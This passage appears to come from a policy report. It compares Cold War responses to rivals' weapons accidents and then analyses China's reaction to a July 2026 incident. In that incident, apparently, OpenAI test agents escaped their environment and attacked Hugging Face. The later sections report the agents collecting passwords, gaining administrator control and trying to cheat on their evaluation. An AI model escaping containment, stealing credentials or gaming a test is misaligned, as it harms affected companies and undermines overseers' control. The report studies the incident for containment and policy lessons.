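Chinese leaders also had a motive to deflect blame. Police in Wuhan had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who warned colleagues about the disease, and his death from it on 7 February made him a hero to the Chinese public. Six days later, the Communist Party removed the top party officials of Hubei and Wuhan. *Virality Project (China)*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes both governments as trying to deflect blame. The evidence about China's motives is thinner, though, because no Chinese equivalent of the Republican memo has leaked.

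Domestic politics doesn't explain everything. The US military isn't allowed to aim propaganda at Americans, and Reuters found no sign that the vaccine campaign targeted them. The campaign's organisers were worried about losing influence in Southeast Asia.

In an AI accident, a government's temptation to blame its rival can grow as its own country becomes more exposed. Once a runaway Chinese system had shut down American hospitals, the American government would have a much stronger reason to work with China on containment, but it would also face angry voters asking why the hospitals had been so easy to break into. Better information about how far the system had spread would correct an underestimate, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to blame Beijing and might increase it. That temptation would probably be strongest in an election year or when officials had ignored a warning.

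## What have states done when a rival lost control of its weapons?

A sunken missile submarine, a poorly guarded warhead or an escaped AI model is much more valuable to a rival government than a coronavirus or a burnt-out reactor. When the Soviet Union, and later Russia, lost control of weapons or had accidents at the sites that made them, Western governments had to weigh the danger against what they could gain, and they responded in very different ways.

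### The CIA's attempt to steal a sunken submarine

On 1 March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 left the Kamchatka Peninsula to patrol the Pacific with three nuclear missiles aboard. About two weeks later it sank 1,560 miles northwest of Hawaii, killing the whole crew. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) uses the CIA's declassified history to describe how the agency tried to raise the wreck from 16,500 feet. The agency wanted the nuclear weapons and the code equipment, according to *The Glomar Explorer*, a review in the CIA's in-house journal.

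CIA engineers decided that the only workable way to raise the 1,750-ton submarine was to fit a sling around it and winch it up into a purpose-built ship, which the agency disguised as a commercial vessel. Senior intelligence officials initially gave the plan a 10% chance of success. In 1972, as relations with Moscow improved, five senior defence officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended cancelling it. They objected to the cost and the political risk, and thought the CIA had overestimated what it would learn. President Richard Nixon told the agency to continue.

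Nixon approved the mission in June 1974, on condition that work not start until he returned from a summit in Moscow. The ship reached the site the day after he left Moscow. He delayed the theft by a few weeks because he wanted better relations, but he didn't call it off.

Two Soviet naval vessels watched the ship for almost 14 days. The mission's director had crates stacked on the helicopter deck so that nobody could land there. In August the ship lifted part of the submarine, but most of it reportedly broke away and fell back to the seabed, taking the missiles and codebooks with it. Russian experts concluded in 1993 that the CIA had recovered at least two nuclear torpedoes. The operation may have cost as much as $500 million.

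After journalists exposed the project in 1975, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to admit the bare facts. The CIA's director, William Colby, argued that confirming the story would put Moscow under "pressure to respond", and President Gerald Ford took his advice. Colby's worry was reasonable, since a Soviet naval officer quoted in Invention & Technology's *Top Secret* warned that going back to the wreck "would mean war."

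In the payoff model, K-129 was an easy case for exploitation. The wreck posed little danger to the United States, and there were no survivors to rescue, so stealing from it didn't interfere with containment. The main risk was a clash with the Soviet navy. An intelligence agency might see an escaped AI model similarly if its developer had already shut it down but a stray copy remained on a server.

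### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

While the CIA was planning to raise K-129, American diplomats were negotiating with the Soviet Union about how to handle nuclear accidents. The two governments signed an agreement on 30 September 1971. Four days later, officials in Washington authorised the CIA to go ahead with the salvage.

The agreement covers nuclear weapons, which the 1986 conventions later left out. Each side must maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, as it thinks necessary. Each must also notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless or destroy it.

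Two other duties deal with false alarms. According to PNND, a network of legislators who support nuclear disarmament, each side must notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects and this creates a risk of war. Each must also give advance notice of missile launches beyond its territory towards the other country. The Federation of American Scientists says that urgent messages go through the hot line between the two capitals and that the agreement has no expiry date.

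Rivals could accept these terms because a warning helps the sender as well as the recipient. If a Soviet missile had launched by accident, Soviet leaders would have badly wanted the Americans to know it was an accident. The agreement also requires each side to reveal very little, since neither has to explain how its weapons work, admit inspectors or accept help.

The agreement is narrow, though. It probably wouldn't cover a submarine lost with all its crew or a leak at a weapons factory, because neither is likely to start a nuclear war. It also relies on the state that has the accident to report it.

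In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up a more permanent system, a secure channel mainly for messages about arms control, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) describe in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Technical staff at the American centre work around the clock, translating incoming messages and passing them to the relevant agencies. The centre now exchanges messages with Russia and more than 50 other partners. Daily use should make such a line more reliable in an emergency, because the staff already know the equipment and the people to call.

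### Why did the United States keep quiet about Kyshtym?

In 1957 buried nuclear waste overheated and exploded at Mayak, a complex near the Soviet town of Kyshtym that made plutonium for weapons. The explosion contaminated a large area and exposed thousands of people to dangerous radiation, according to intelligence reports summarised by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. One CIA report, from May 1958, drew on conversations with Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair.

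Rabl (2012) writes in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that by 1960, informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the accident. The agency could have given American diplomats a propaganda victory, but it kept the information secret. The Soviet government didn't admit the disaster until 1989.

Rabl's explanation is that publicity would have damaged the image of the new nuclear industry and led Americans to ask about safety at Hanford, the US government's plutonium site. He adds that US government laboratories played down the accounts of Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet scientist who wrote about the disaster in the 1970s.

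This motive is plausible, since Hanford also stored radioactive waste from making plutonium, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Spy agencies keep most of what they learn secret, and publishing this information could have exposed informants or revealed what American aircraft could photograph. In 1977 the CIA released 14 documents on the accident and withheld 15 others, mostly on national security grounds, according to the press report *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. Those grounds could have included protecting sources, protecting the industry or both.

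The laboratories' statements are somewhat better evidence for Rabl's view, because an agency that only wanted to protect its informants could have kept quiet about Medvedev. But the scientists may have honestly doubted him, particularly if they hadn't seen the CIA's files. A 1950s memo giving Hanford as the reason for silence would be much more convincing.

If Rabl is right, a government can stay quiet about a rival's accident because it fears questions about its own safety. American officials who discovered an accident at a Chinese AI company might do the same if American companies trained their models similarly. Their silence would spare China some embarrassment but keep other countries from learning about the danger.

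### The accusations over Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military biological facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent.

American officials had no chance to help, because the outbreak had been over for months when they first heard rumours of the accident that October, after a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany mentioned it. Analysts then looked again at satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks. The outbreak suggested that the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons.

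On 17 March 1980, during a conference in Geneva to review the convention, the American ambassador raised the matter in Moscow. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, the Soviet government replied three days later that people had caught anthrax from infected meat. It denied that there had been a quarantine and accused Washington of trying to cast doubt on the convention. The official who delivered the reply also complained that everything the ambassador had said in private was in the press within 24 hours.

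The Soviet Union would probably have issued a denial even without the leak, because a truthful answer would have meant admitting to an illegal weapons programme. But the leak gave Soviet diplomats an excuse to dismiss the question as propaganda. A government that had secretly broken an agreement on AI would have a similar reason to lie about an accident, even if its rival asked politely and kept the conversation private.

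American officials also disagreed with each other. In the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment*, from March 1980, an intelligence committee found a high probability that the site still had an active biological weapons programme. The State Department accepted that weapons stocks were involved in the accident, but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them. According to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*, a State Department spokesman called the Soviet explanation of infected meat "plausible" before senior officials said they weren't satisfied.

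The Reagan administration made Sverdlovsk a major part of its case against the Soviet Union. The CIA's *CBW SIG Issues*, an options paper for senior officials, recommended using United Nations debates to keep criticizing Soviet activities. It also supported a meeting of the convention's members to improve verification. The accusations were therefore both propaganda and a legitimate attempt to enforce a treaty.

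They were also largely correct. In February 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin told President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological weapons site. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had found the Soviet explanation credible, then led a team to the city. The resulting study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

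But the Americans had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators eventually found that claim unsubstantiated. Wampler and Blanton think this probably added to Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk. The accusations didn't end the Soviet programme either. After the accident, Soviet officials set up a new anthrax facility in Kazakhstan, where scientists produced a strain three times as lethal.

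### The Kursk and the mini-submarine

The Russian submarine Kursk sank in the Barents Sea on 12 August 2000 with 118 people aboard. The navy didn't confirm the accident until 14 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Brings In Britain to Help Rescue Sub*. Britain, the United States and other countries immediately offered help, but Russia refused it, the fact-checking site Polygraph found.

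*The Kursk Accident* (Chuen, Moltz and Sokov, 2000) gives a day-by-day account of the rescue attempt. Russian crews tried repeatedly to attach their own rescue vessels to the submarine, but strong currents, bad weather and apparent damage to a hatch hindered them. On 16 August, four days after the sinking, Russia formally asked Britain for help, and it also turned to Norway. A ship carrying a British rescue submarine, the LR5, arrived late on 19 August, and Norwegian divers arrived the next day. Everyone aboard had died by the time the divers opened the rear hatch on 21 August and found that the submarine had flooded.

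Asking for help sooner might not have saved anyone, since a Russian admiral said the sailors in the bow had probably died within minutes. But officials couldn't have been sure of that when they turned down the first offers. Most of the equipment had to travel by sea, so each day of hesitation delayed its arrival.

Russia remained secretive after accepting help. The Russians planned to put three of their own men on the LR5's first dive and to let only them enter the Kursk. The LR5 never dived, and its pilot, Paddy Heron, complained that the Russians kept changing or cancelling plans, according to The Independent. The newspaper also quoted a complaint that Russian disinformation had nearly endangered the divers. Meanwhile, Russian officials and newspapers suggested that a foreign submarine, possibly a British one, had hit the Kursk. Britain denied this and kept helping.

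In August 2005 a Russian mini-submarine became caught in nets and cables 190 metres down, off Kamchatka. Pope writes in *Inside the British Operation* that it was heading to a secret underwater facility with seven men in a space designed for four. This time Russia asked for help quickly. The Royal Air Force flew in Scorpio 45, a remote-controlled vehicle that cut the submarine free in about five hours, according to The Engineer's *Yellow submarine rescue*. All seven men survived.

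Sergei Markov, who led a council that advised the Kremlin, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Cooperation results in sub rescue*) that Russia had learned the lessons of the Kursk and hadn't "put secrecy first." He had an interest in saying so, but Russia's quick request for help supports his claim. The British were also well prepared, since their Scorpio team had spent two weeks in a submarine rescue exercise several weeks earlier (NATO, 2005). Russia could also accept their help more easily because they didn't need to enter the mini-submarine or visit the secret facility.

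### Should Washington hasten the Soviet collapse?

In August 1991 hardliners held Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in a failed coup, and the Soviet Union began to break up. Its nuclear weapons were spread across several republics that might soon become independent. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington, show that President George H. W. Bush's advisers disagreed about whether this was good news.

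At a National Security Council meeting on 5 September, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney argued that "the voluntary breakup of the Soviet Union is in our interest." He thought a divided enemy would be less of a threat. Secretary of State James Baker answered by pointing to the bloodshed in Yugoslavia. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought dividing control of the long-range nuclear weapons among several republics was worth the loss of unified control, because any one republic could launch only a smaller attack. But his own briefing memo for the meeting had stressed the dangers of disintegration.

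Cheney and Baker disagreed mostly about which danger mattered more. Cheney worried about a deliberate attack by a strong rival, which a Soviet breakup would make less likely, while Baker worried about violence and disorder in a country full of nuclear weapons. A serious Chinese AI accident could divide an American cabinet in a similar way. Some officials might be pleased to see a competitor weakened, and others might fear that a weakened China couldn't contain its own system.

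Bush supported the Soviet central government. He told Gorbachev in October that "we support the center and you personally", although he knew this was losing him votes at home. He had announced large cuts in American nuclear forces on 27 September, hoping Moscow would reciprocate before Gorbachev lost power. The Soviets replied with their own cuts on 5 October. The Archive's editors believe the union's dissolution in December would otherwise have left hundreds or even thousands more warheads scattered across the republics.

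### The Nunn-Lugar programme

Senator Sam Nunn went to Moscow soon after the coup and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear weapons during those three days. Gorbachev said he "absolutely" had, but Nunn wasn't reassured. He and Senator Richard Lugar sponsored a law to help secure the weapons with American money. By 7 October, according to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of the Consultations*, American and Soviet officials were already discussing the command and control of nuclear weapons and how to store and transport warheads safely. Bush signed the law on 12 December, with $400 million for the first year.

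*Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) includes a CIA list of 3,429 strategic (long-range) warheads outside Russia. Soviet nuclear security had relied on the secret police and on isolating nuclear workers, and sites lacked many of the protections used in the United States. Those controls weakened along with the Soviet state. In July 1993 two of Russia's main weapons centres couldn't pay their staff, and in 1994 the American embassy reported "holes in the fence" at nuclear facilities. An unpaid engineer or guard might have been tempted to sell something.

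The programme helped move nuclear weapons out of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and helped Russia destroy the missiles and submarines it had promised to give up under the START I treaty. American, Russian and Kazakh soldiers and scientists did much of the work together. Some of the spending was very modest, such as the $5,000 officials approved in 1996 for lunches, dinners and mementos to mark the dismantling of a missile and the destruction of its silo in Ukraine.

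The work later expanded to chemical and biological weapons. The American Security Project's *Fact Sheet* credits the programme with deactivating 7,619 strategic nuclear warheads and destroying 33 submarines that could launch ballistic missiles.

Russian officials took the money without fully trusting the Americans. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, warned Yeltsin that Washington wanted a complete inventory of Russian nuclear weapons to bring them under American control. He suggested turning to Europeans, but also thought some agreements with the Americans could benefit both sides. His suspicion didn't stop the programme, which suggests that a state can accept a rival's help while assuming the rival also wants its secrets.

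Blanton and Savranskaya give the programme much of the credit for no warheads having leaked. They contrast this with Cheney's warning in December 1991 that as many as 250 weapons could go astray even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of them. But Cheney calculated the 250 from a percentage he had chosen as an example, so the difference between 250 and zero doesn't measure what the programme achieved.

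Russia also had its own strong reasons to keep its weapons. Yeltsin told Baker in January 1992 that his government was considering secretly disabling the missiles in the other republics by switching a part during routine maintenance. Given the state of Russia's nuclear sites, the programme probably did reduce the danger, but nobody knows how many warheads would have leaked without it.

The United States had unusually strong reasons to help. A stolen warhead could have ended up in an American city, and Russia badly needed money, which the United States could easily provide. The programme's first-year budget was smaller than the estimated cost of raising part of K-129, even before adjusting for inflation. The programme also destroyed weapons that Russia could have used against the United States, which improved the American position relative to Russia's.

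Helping with an AI accident would usually lack that last attraction, because a rescued Chinese company would probably go on competing with American firms. American leaders might find it easier to help if China agreed to delete the model afterwards. But checking the deletion would be harder than counting warheads as they left Ukraine, because officials can't easily prove that nobody has kept a copy of a file.

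### Danger, value and secrecy

| Case | Main response | Danger to the onlooker | Value to a rival | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-129, 1968–74 | Theft | Very low | High: weapons and codes | Hid the theft |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Silence | Very low | Moderate: information about plutonium production | Both governments hid the accident |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Accusation | Low from the leak, higher from the weapons programme | Moderate: evidence of a treaty violation | Prevented an investigation until 1992 |
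| Kursk, 2000 | Help | Low, though Norway was close to its reactors | High: a modern submarine | Delayed and hampered the rescue |
| Mini-submarine, 2005 | Help | None | Some: a secret facility nearby | Didn't prevent a quick request |
| Soviet arsenal, from 1991 | Help | Very high | Very high: warheads and material | Caused suspicion, but work went ahead |

Western governments made by far their largest effort to help when the danger to themselves was greatest. The value of the technology explains their choices much less well. The United States spent a fortune trying to steal a few warheads from K-129, a Soviet submarine that had sunk to the seabed, and less than 20 years later it was paying to send thousands of warheads back to Russia. The important difference was probably that criminals or hostile governments could obtain the later warheads, while only a very rich state could reach K-129.

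But Britain had almost nothing to fear from either of the stricken submarines, so danger wasn't necessary for help here, just as it wasn't after the earthquakes in Greece and Turkey. Sailors might still have been alive in both submarines, and sympathy was probably a major reason for helping.

Secrecy delayed the Kursk rescue but made the operation to steal the K-129 possible. A government that hides an accident may therefore keep out rivals who want to help without stopping those who want to steal.

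The timing of the cases seriously weakens this explanation. All three cases of help came as the Cold War was ending or afterwards, while the theft, the silence and the first accusations came during it. Better relations could therefore explain the pattern just as well as greater danger does. Russia in the 1990s was also poor and needed its former enemy's money, unlike China today. The 1971 agreement shows that committed rivals can cooperate on accidents, but it required only warnings.

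Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they were chosen to illustrate different responses, so they can't show how often governments steal, help or keep quiet. The accidents were all Soviet or Russian and the onlookers all Western, so the cases also can't show how Moscow or Beijing would treat an American accident. The record probably understates theft, too, because some operations may still be secret. The public learned of the K-129 operation in the 1970s only because journalists found out, and the CIA didn't declassify substantial information about it until 2010.

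## How did China respond when OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where they were being tested and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents (copies of the models, each working on its own task) that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August.

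The damage was small. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, collected passwords and keys, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models.

Hugging Face had already shut the models out by the time OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, so the Chinese government never had to choose between helping and hindering containment. It could only decide what to say about the accident and what to learn from it.

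### The foreign ministry's silence

China's diplomats don't seem to have used the escape to criticise the United States, though they had an easy opportunity. The day after OpenAI's admission, a spokesman presented a Chinese position paper calling for international cyber rules that keep pace with technologies such as AI. The transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2026*, doesn't mention the escape, and neither do the ministry's transcripts for 23, 24 and 27 July.

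The ministry may not have mentioned the escape simply because nobody asked about it. Reporters' questions about AI at these briefings concerned an American accusation that the Chinese company Moonshot had copied a model, and the coming summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On 24 July the spokesman said that China was ready to work with the United States on what the two presidents had agreed about AI. With the summit approaching, the ministry had good reason not to raise an American company's embarrassment unprompted.

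In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi called for AI to remain under human control. This was probably not a response to the escape, because he spoke four days before OpenAI's admission, when the public didn't know whose AI had attacked Hugging Face.

### What did state media and the security ministry do with the story?

Chinese state media were much less restrained. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, found that state-led channels on the social network Weibo promoted the hashtags "OpenAI lost control of its model" and "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model". The second referred to GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) that Hugging Face had used in its investigation. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that GLM-5.2 had "saved the day", and Anquan Neican, a cybersecurity think tank, concluded that Chinese models were better than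 American ones at cyber defence.

This was propaganda, though Beijing may not have ordered all of it. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese outlets know nationalism draws an audience and often give stories a patriotic angle without being told to. So an American official who complained about the hashtags might be complaining to people who hadn't planned them.

The state-run China Daily used the incident to promote Chinese AI models. *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* (Cheng, 2026), published on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's admission, presented them as a cheaper alternative to American models and a dependable fallback when those models refuse a task. The article reported that Zhipu's platform had over 4 million registered users, then promoted new or forthcoming models from three other Chinese companies.

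The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, used the escape to warn the Chinese public that their phones and computers might be the next target of an AI that "breaks out of jail" (as translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics). Warning one's own citizens is a normal part of standing aside. But the ministry also said, misleadingly, that leading American models had been unable to handle the malicious code. The models' safety filters had blocked the request, so nobody found out whether the models could have handled the code.

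### Chinese security experts studied the failure

The experts were more interested in stopping a similar attack in China. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, published two commentaries in July. He was struck by the agents' persistence. A human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and still get in on the next attempt. He recommended hard limits on how long agents run, how much computing power they use and which networks they can reach, with an automatic cut-off at the first abnormal behaviour.

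Zhou also said the main lesson for China was that companies in fields such as finance and healthcare needed models they could run and control themselves, not that Chinese models had beaten American ones. He advised these companies to have a dedicated security agent to watch their other agents, which suits his business but is still reasonable advice.

On 29 August, Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published a report on the escape that drew heavily on the two investigations published three days earlier. ChinaTalk describes the report's tone as strong but neutral and technical. The newspaper proposed no new policy. In a separate article, it interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, who argued that defenders must use AI to fight AI and treat every agent as a possible insider threat.

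OpenAI and the outside investigators had made this easier by publishing Chinese translations of their reports. The evidence doesn't quite show that detailed disclosure turned Chinese coverage from gloating to study, since Zhou was already writing seriously in July and a science newspaper would probably have been more serious than Weibo in any month. But Chinese engineers could learn a good deal from the reports without stealing anything, and whatever they learned about containing agents would make an accident in China less likely too.

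### Yuyuan Tantian's essay on the "American disease"

On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long attack on American AI. The channel often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian demanded proof, before any substantive talks between the two governments, that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also wanted both sides to agree on how to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition.

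The content of "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease" (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026) doesn't suggest a response to the reports of 26 August, although its timing does. The essay's main target was Anthropic, OpenAI's American competitor. It opens by repeating a warning from China's industry ministry that Anthropic's programming tool could send users' locations abroad without consent. Neither Bloomberg's report nor ChinaTalk's long extracts mention the attack on Hugging Face.

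This omission would be strange if Beijing had wanted to exploit the accident, because OpenAI had just published a detailed confession. The essay's complaints about access and control are better explained by Chinese officials' fear that others could use Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, against their country, and by their resentment at being denied access to it. The officials were also negotiating over the agenda for talks before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September.

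The essay is partly propaganda and partly an opening position in those negotiations. A shared definition of a security threat and equal disclosure rules would both be useful in a real emergency. But Yuyuan Tantian made the rules a condition for talks, so Beijing could also use the demand to delay cooperation.

| Speaker | Main use of the accident | Secondary use |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | None at four briefings | General calls for cooperation on AI |
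| Ministry of State Security | Warning its own public | Propaganda |
| State-led Weibo channels | Propaganda | None obvious |
| Xinhua | Propaganda | Commercial gain |
| China Daily | Commercial gain | Propaganda |
| Zhou Hongyi | Technical learning | Commercial gain |
| Huang Wenhong and Science and Technology Daily | Technical learning | None obvious |
| Yuyuan Tantian | Propaganda, with little apparent link to the escape | Conditional offer of talks |

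None of these speakers seems to have proposed that the two countries deal with this accident together. Zhou came closest, calling for more rigorous disclosure of AI security incidents that separates confirmed facts from speculation.

### Did a Chinese model save Hugging Face?

GLM-5.2 was useful, but the claim that it saved Hugging Face doesn't fit the evidence. The best source is the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, before anyone could make the culprit's nationality part of the story. Hugging Face's own monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the break-in. The company doesn't say which models that system used.

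To work out what the intruders had done, staff first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the sequence, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

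Some news organisations soon credited the model with a larger role. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used it to "detect the attack", and China Daily wrote that it had helped to "analyze and contain" the incident. TechNode (2026), which covers Chinese technology, kept to the original account that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to complete its forensic analysis. Because part of the American press was already exaggerating the model's role, Chinese state media had little need to invent anything.

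Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, gave some support to the stronger version of the claim. He told CNBC that the company had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and had been "able to contain it very quickly using this model". But the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both August reports closely, found no evidence that open models had provided any significant defence during the attack. ChinaTalk similarly concluded that the model was mostly used to investigate afterwards.

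The attack was also fading for reasons unrelated to GLM-5.2. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' test runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents hoped to learn how OpenAI's test would score them, but they weren't learning this from the break-in. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

Jernite and Patel may both be right, because analysis is part of containment. A company can't be confident that an intruder is gone until it knows which passwords and keys the intruder took. GLM-5.2 probably shortened how long the stolen credentials worked. Without it, Hugging Face could have used another open model, or had people read the logs over several days while it replaced every credential as a precaution. Another model would have been weaker, since CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was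 probably the most capable model of its kind when it came out in June.

Nobody in China decided to help. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 a month earlier for anyone to download, so Hugging Face needed no permission to use it. However useful the model was, its use doesn't show that China treated the incident as a shared emergency.

This help was still unusually easy to accept. After Hurricane Katrina and the sinking of the Kursk, the United States and Russia had to decide whether to let foreigners in and what to show them. Hugging Face ran the Chinese model on its own machines, and no attack data or passwords left its systems. Tools that a rival has already published could be valuable in a later accident for the same reason, particularly if the two governments aren't speaking.

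Attackers can download the same tools, though, and developers may become less willing to publish them. In August Z.ai announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks of safety work. Only selected security partners would have access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai withheld a later model for six months and an American company had its accident in the second month, that company would have to ask Z.ai for access, and someone in China would have to decide whether to grant it.

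### Why opportunism was so easy

China risked almost nothing by gloating. In the payoff model, h and x were both zero because the attack had already ended, so China could neither raise nor lower the chance of containing it. Helping would have used resources (c) without achieving anything, while exploitation brought some gain (G) regardless of China's exposure (L). Under the model, any onlooker would therefore exploit the accident, even one that would rush to help in a real emergency.

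So we can't learn much from this case about which kind of onlooker China is. China's response fits the model's prediction about propaganda and sales. But there was no containment left to interfere with, so the response doesn't show that Beijing would give up anything for safety.

The model itself, the most valuable thing to steal, was probably also out of reach. OpenAI's account describes agents reaching out from the company's own systems and mentions no copies of the model running elsewhere. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had driven the attack. A foreign intelligence service had no obvious copy outside the company to steal, although any attempt to break into OpenAI's network might have stayed secret.

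China was more exposed than the actual harm suggests. Hugging Face distributes models worldwide, including those of the Chinese company Z.ai. The agents gained administrator-level control over several of Hugging Face's internal clusters. If they had tried to alter popular models and succeeded, Chinese companies could have downloaded the altered versions. The public models were unharmed because the agents were instead trying to cheat on a test.

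Chinese leaders don't seem to have drawn this conclusion with much urgency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom ChinaTalk cites, thinks Beijing will need to see AI safety as a domestic priority before it takes meaningful action, as happened with climate policy. In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing expects such threats to reach China eventually but doesn't yet feel hurried. American officials saw COVID-19 similarly in January 2020, as a foreign problem that could become theirs. One difference is that Chinese engineers had a full technical account to study before anything similar happened to them.

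The gloating also did no visible lasting damage to diplomacy, since the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September. A state of origin could probably tolerate similar mockery again, but it is much harder to say whether it could do so while its hospitals were failing.

### The American argument about Chinese models

Americans also used the accident to argue about China, and they began before they knew who was responsible. On 19 July David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited the attack on Hugging Face and wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He said the limits only made the United States less competitive. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his post the day before OpenAI's admission. Hugging Face had then said only that the attacker might be a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open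 model, so as far as the public knew, it could have been a Chinese model.

Sacks had made a similar argument earlier, calling GLM-5.2 nearly as good as the best American models and warning against anything that would "slow our companies down", according to CTech. Restrictions on Anthropic's models and the delayed release of OpenAI's latest one had already increased interest in the Chinese alternative before the incident. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, said developers increasingly saw a risk in relying only on American models they couldn't run themselves. The incident gave them a memorable example of that risk.

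American safeguards did drive Hugging Face to a Chinese model for one urgent task. The company had tried American models first and switched only when they refused. But it also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it advised companies to have a model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

Vetting defenders in advance is a less drastic remedy than removing safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams fuller access (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's models had also carried out the attack with reduced safeguards, because the company wanted to measure their full hacking ability. The incident is therefore arguably a stronger case for keeping safeguards than for weakening them. Analysts quoted by TechRadar similarly warned that the answer "is not simply to remove them".

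If American companies lose customers to Chinese competitors after an accident, they could still loosen their models' limits to compete, which could make another accident more likely. The payoff model leaves this out because it covers only one accident.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that such a ban would have left an American company without a tool it needed to defend itself against another American company's AI. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors and that they compete with American ones, but he argues that officials should test where each country's models help or harm security before restricting them. This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it depends on GLM-5.2 having made a real difference to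 the company's defense. Sherman also repeats the claim that the model helped to detect the breach.

*What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), an expert comment from the British think tank Chatham House, criticises Washington and Beijing for spending the week arguing about whose models the world should use when what a model had done was more important. It points out that the escaped models ran on American chips in an American data centre, so a ban on Chinese AI would not have stopped them. Beijing was also competing for customers and influence, promoting open models and its own new international AI organisation.

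This makes it harder to treat the Chinese response as unusually cynical. The United States, which had the accident, was also using it to argue over trade and market share, and it had less excuse because the lessons about containment applied there first.

### What if the accident had been Chinese?

No accident of similar scale at a Chinese developer seems to have become public, so nobody can compare the American government's reaction with China's. Chinese companies may still have had one, since an accident that stays inside a developer's network can remain secret.

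The closest Chinese counterpart is Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3. The company announced that the model had a dangerous ability before releasing it, and no harm had occurred, so this was not an accident.

Washington's behaviour in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how it would respond to a Chinese AI escape. No Chinese AI had escaped, yet the administration was considering its ban and a senior White House official was accusing Moonshot of copying. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered trade restrictions on several Chinese AI companies. If a Chinese company's agents had broken into an American company, supporters of these measures would have had their best argument yet. A ban would probably have been the first serious proposal, and it could have looked like self-protection.

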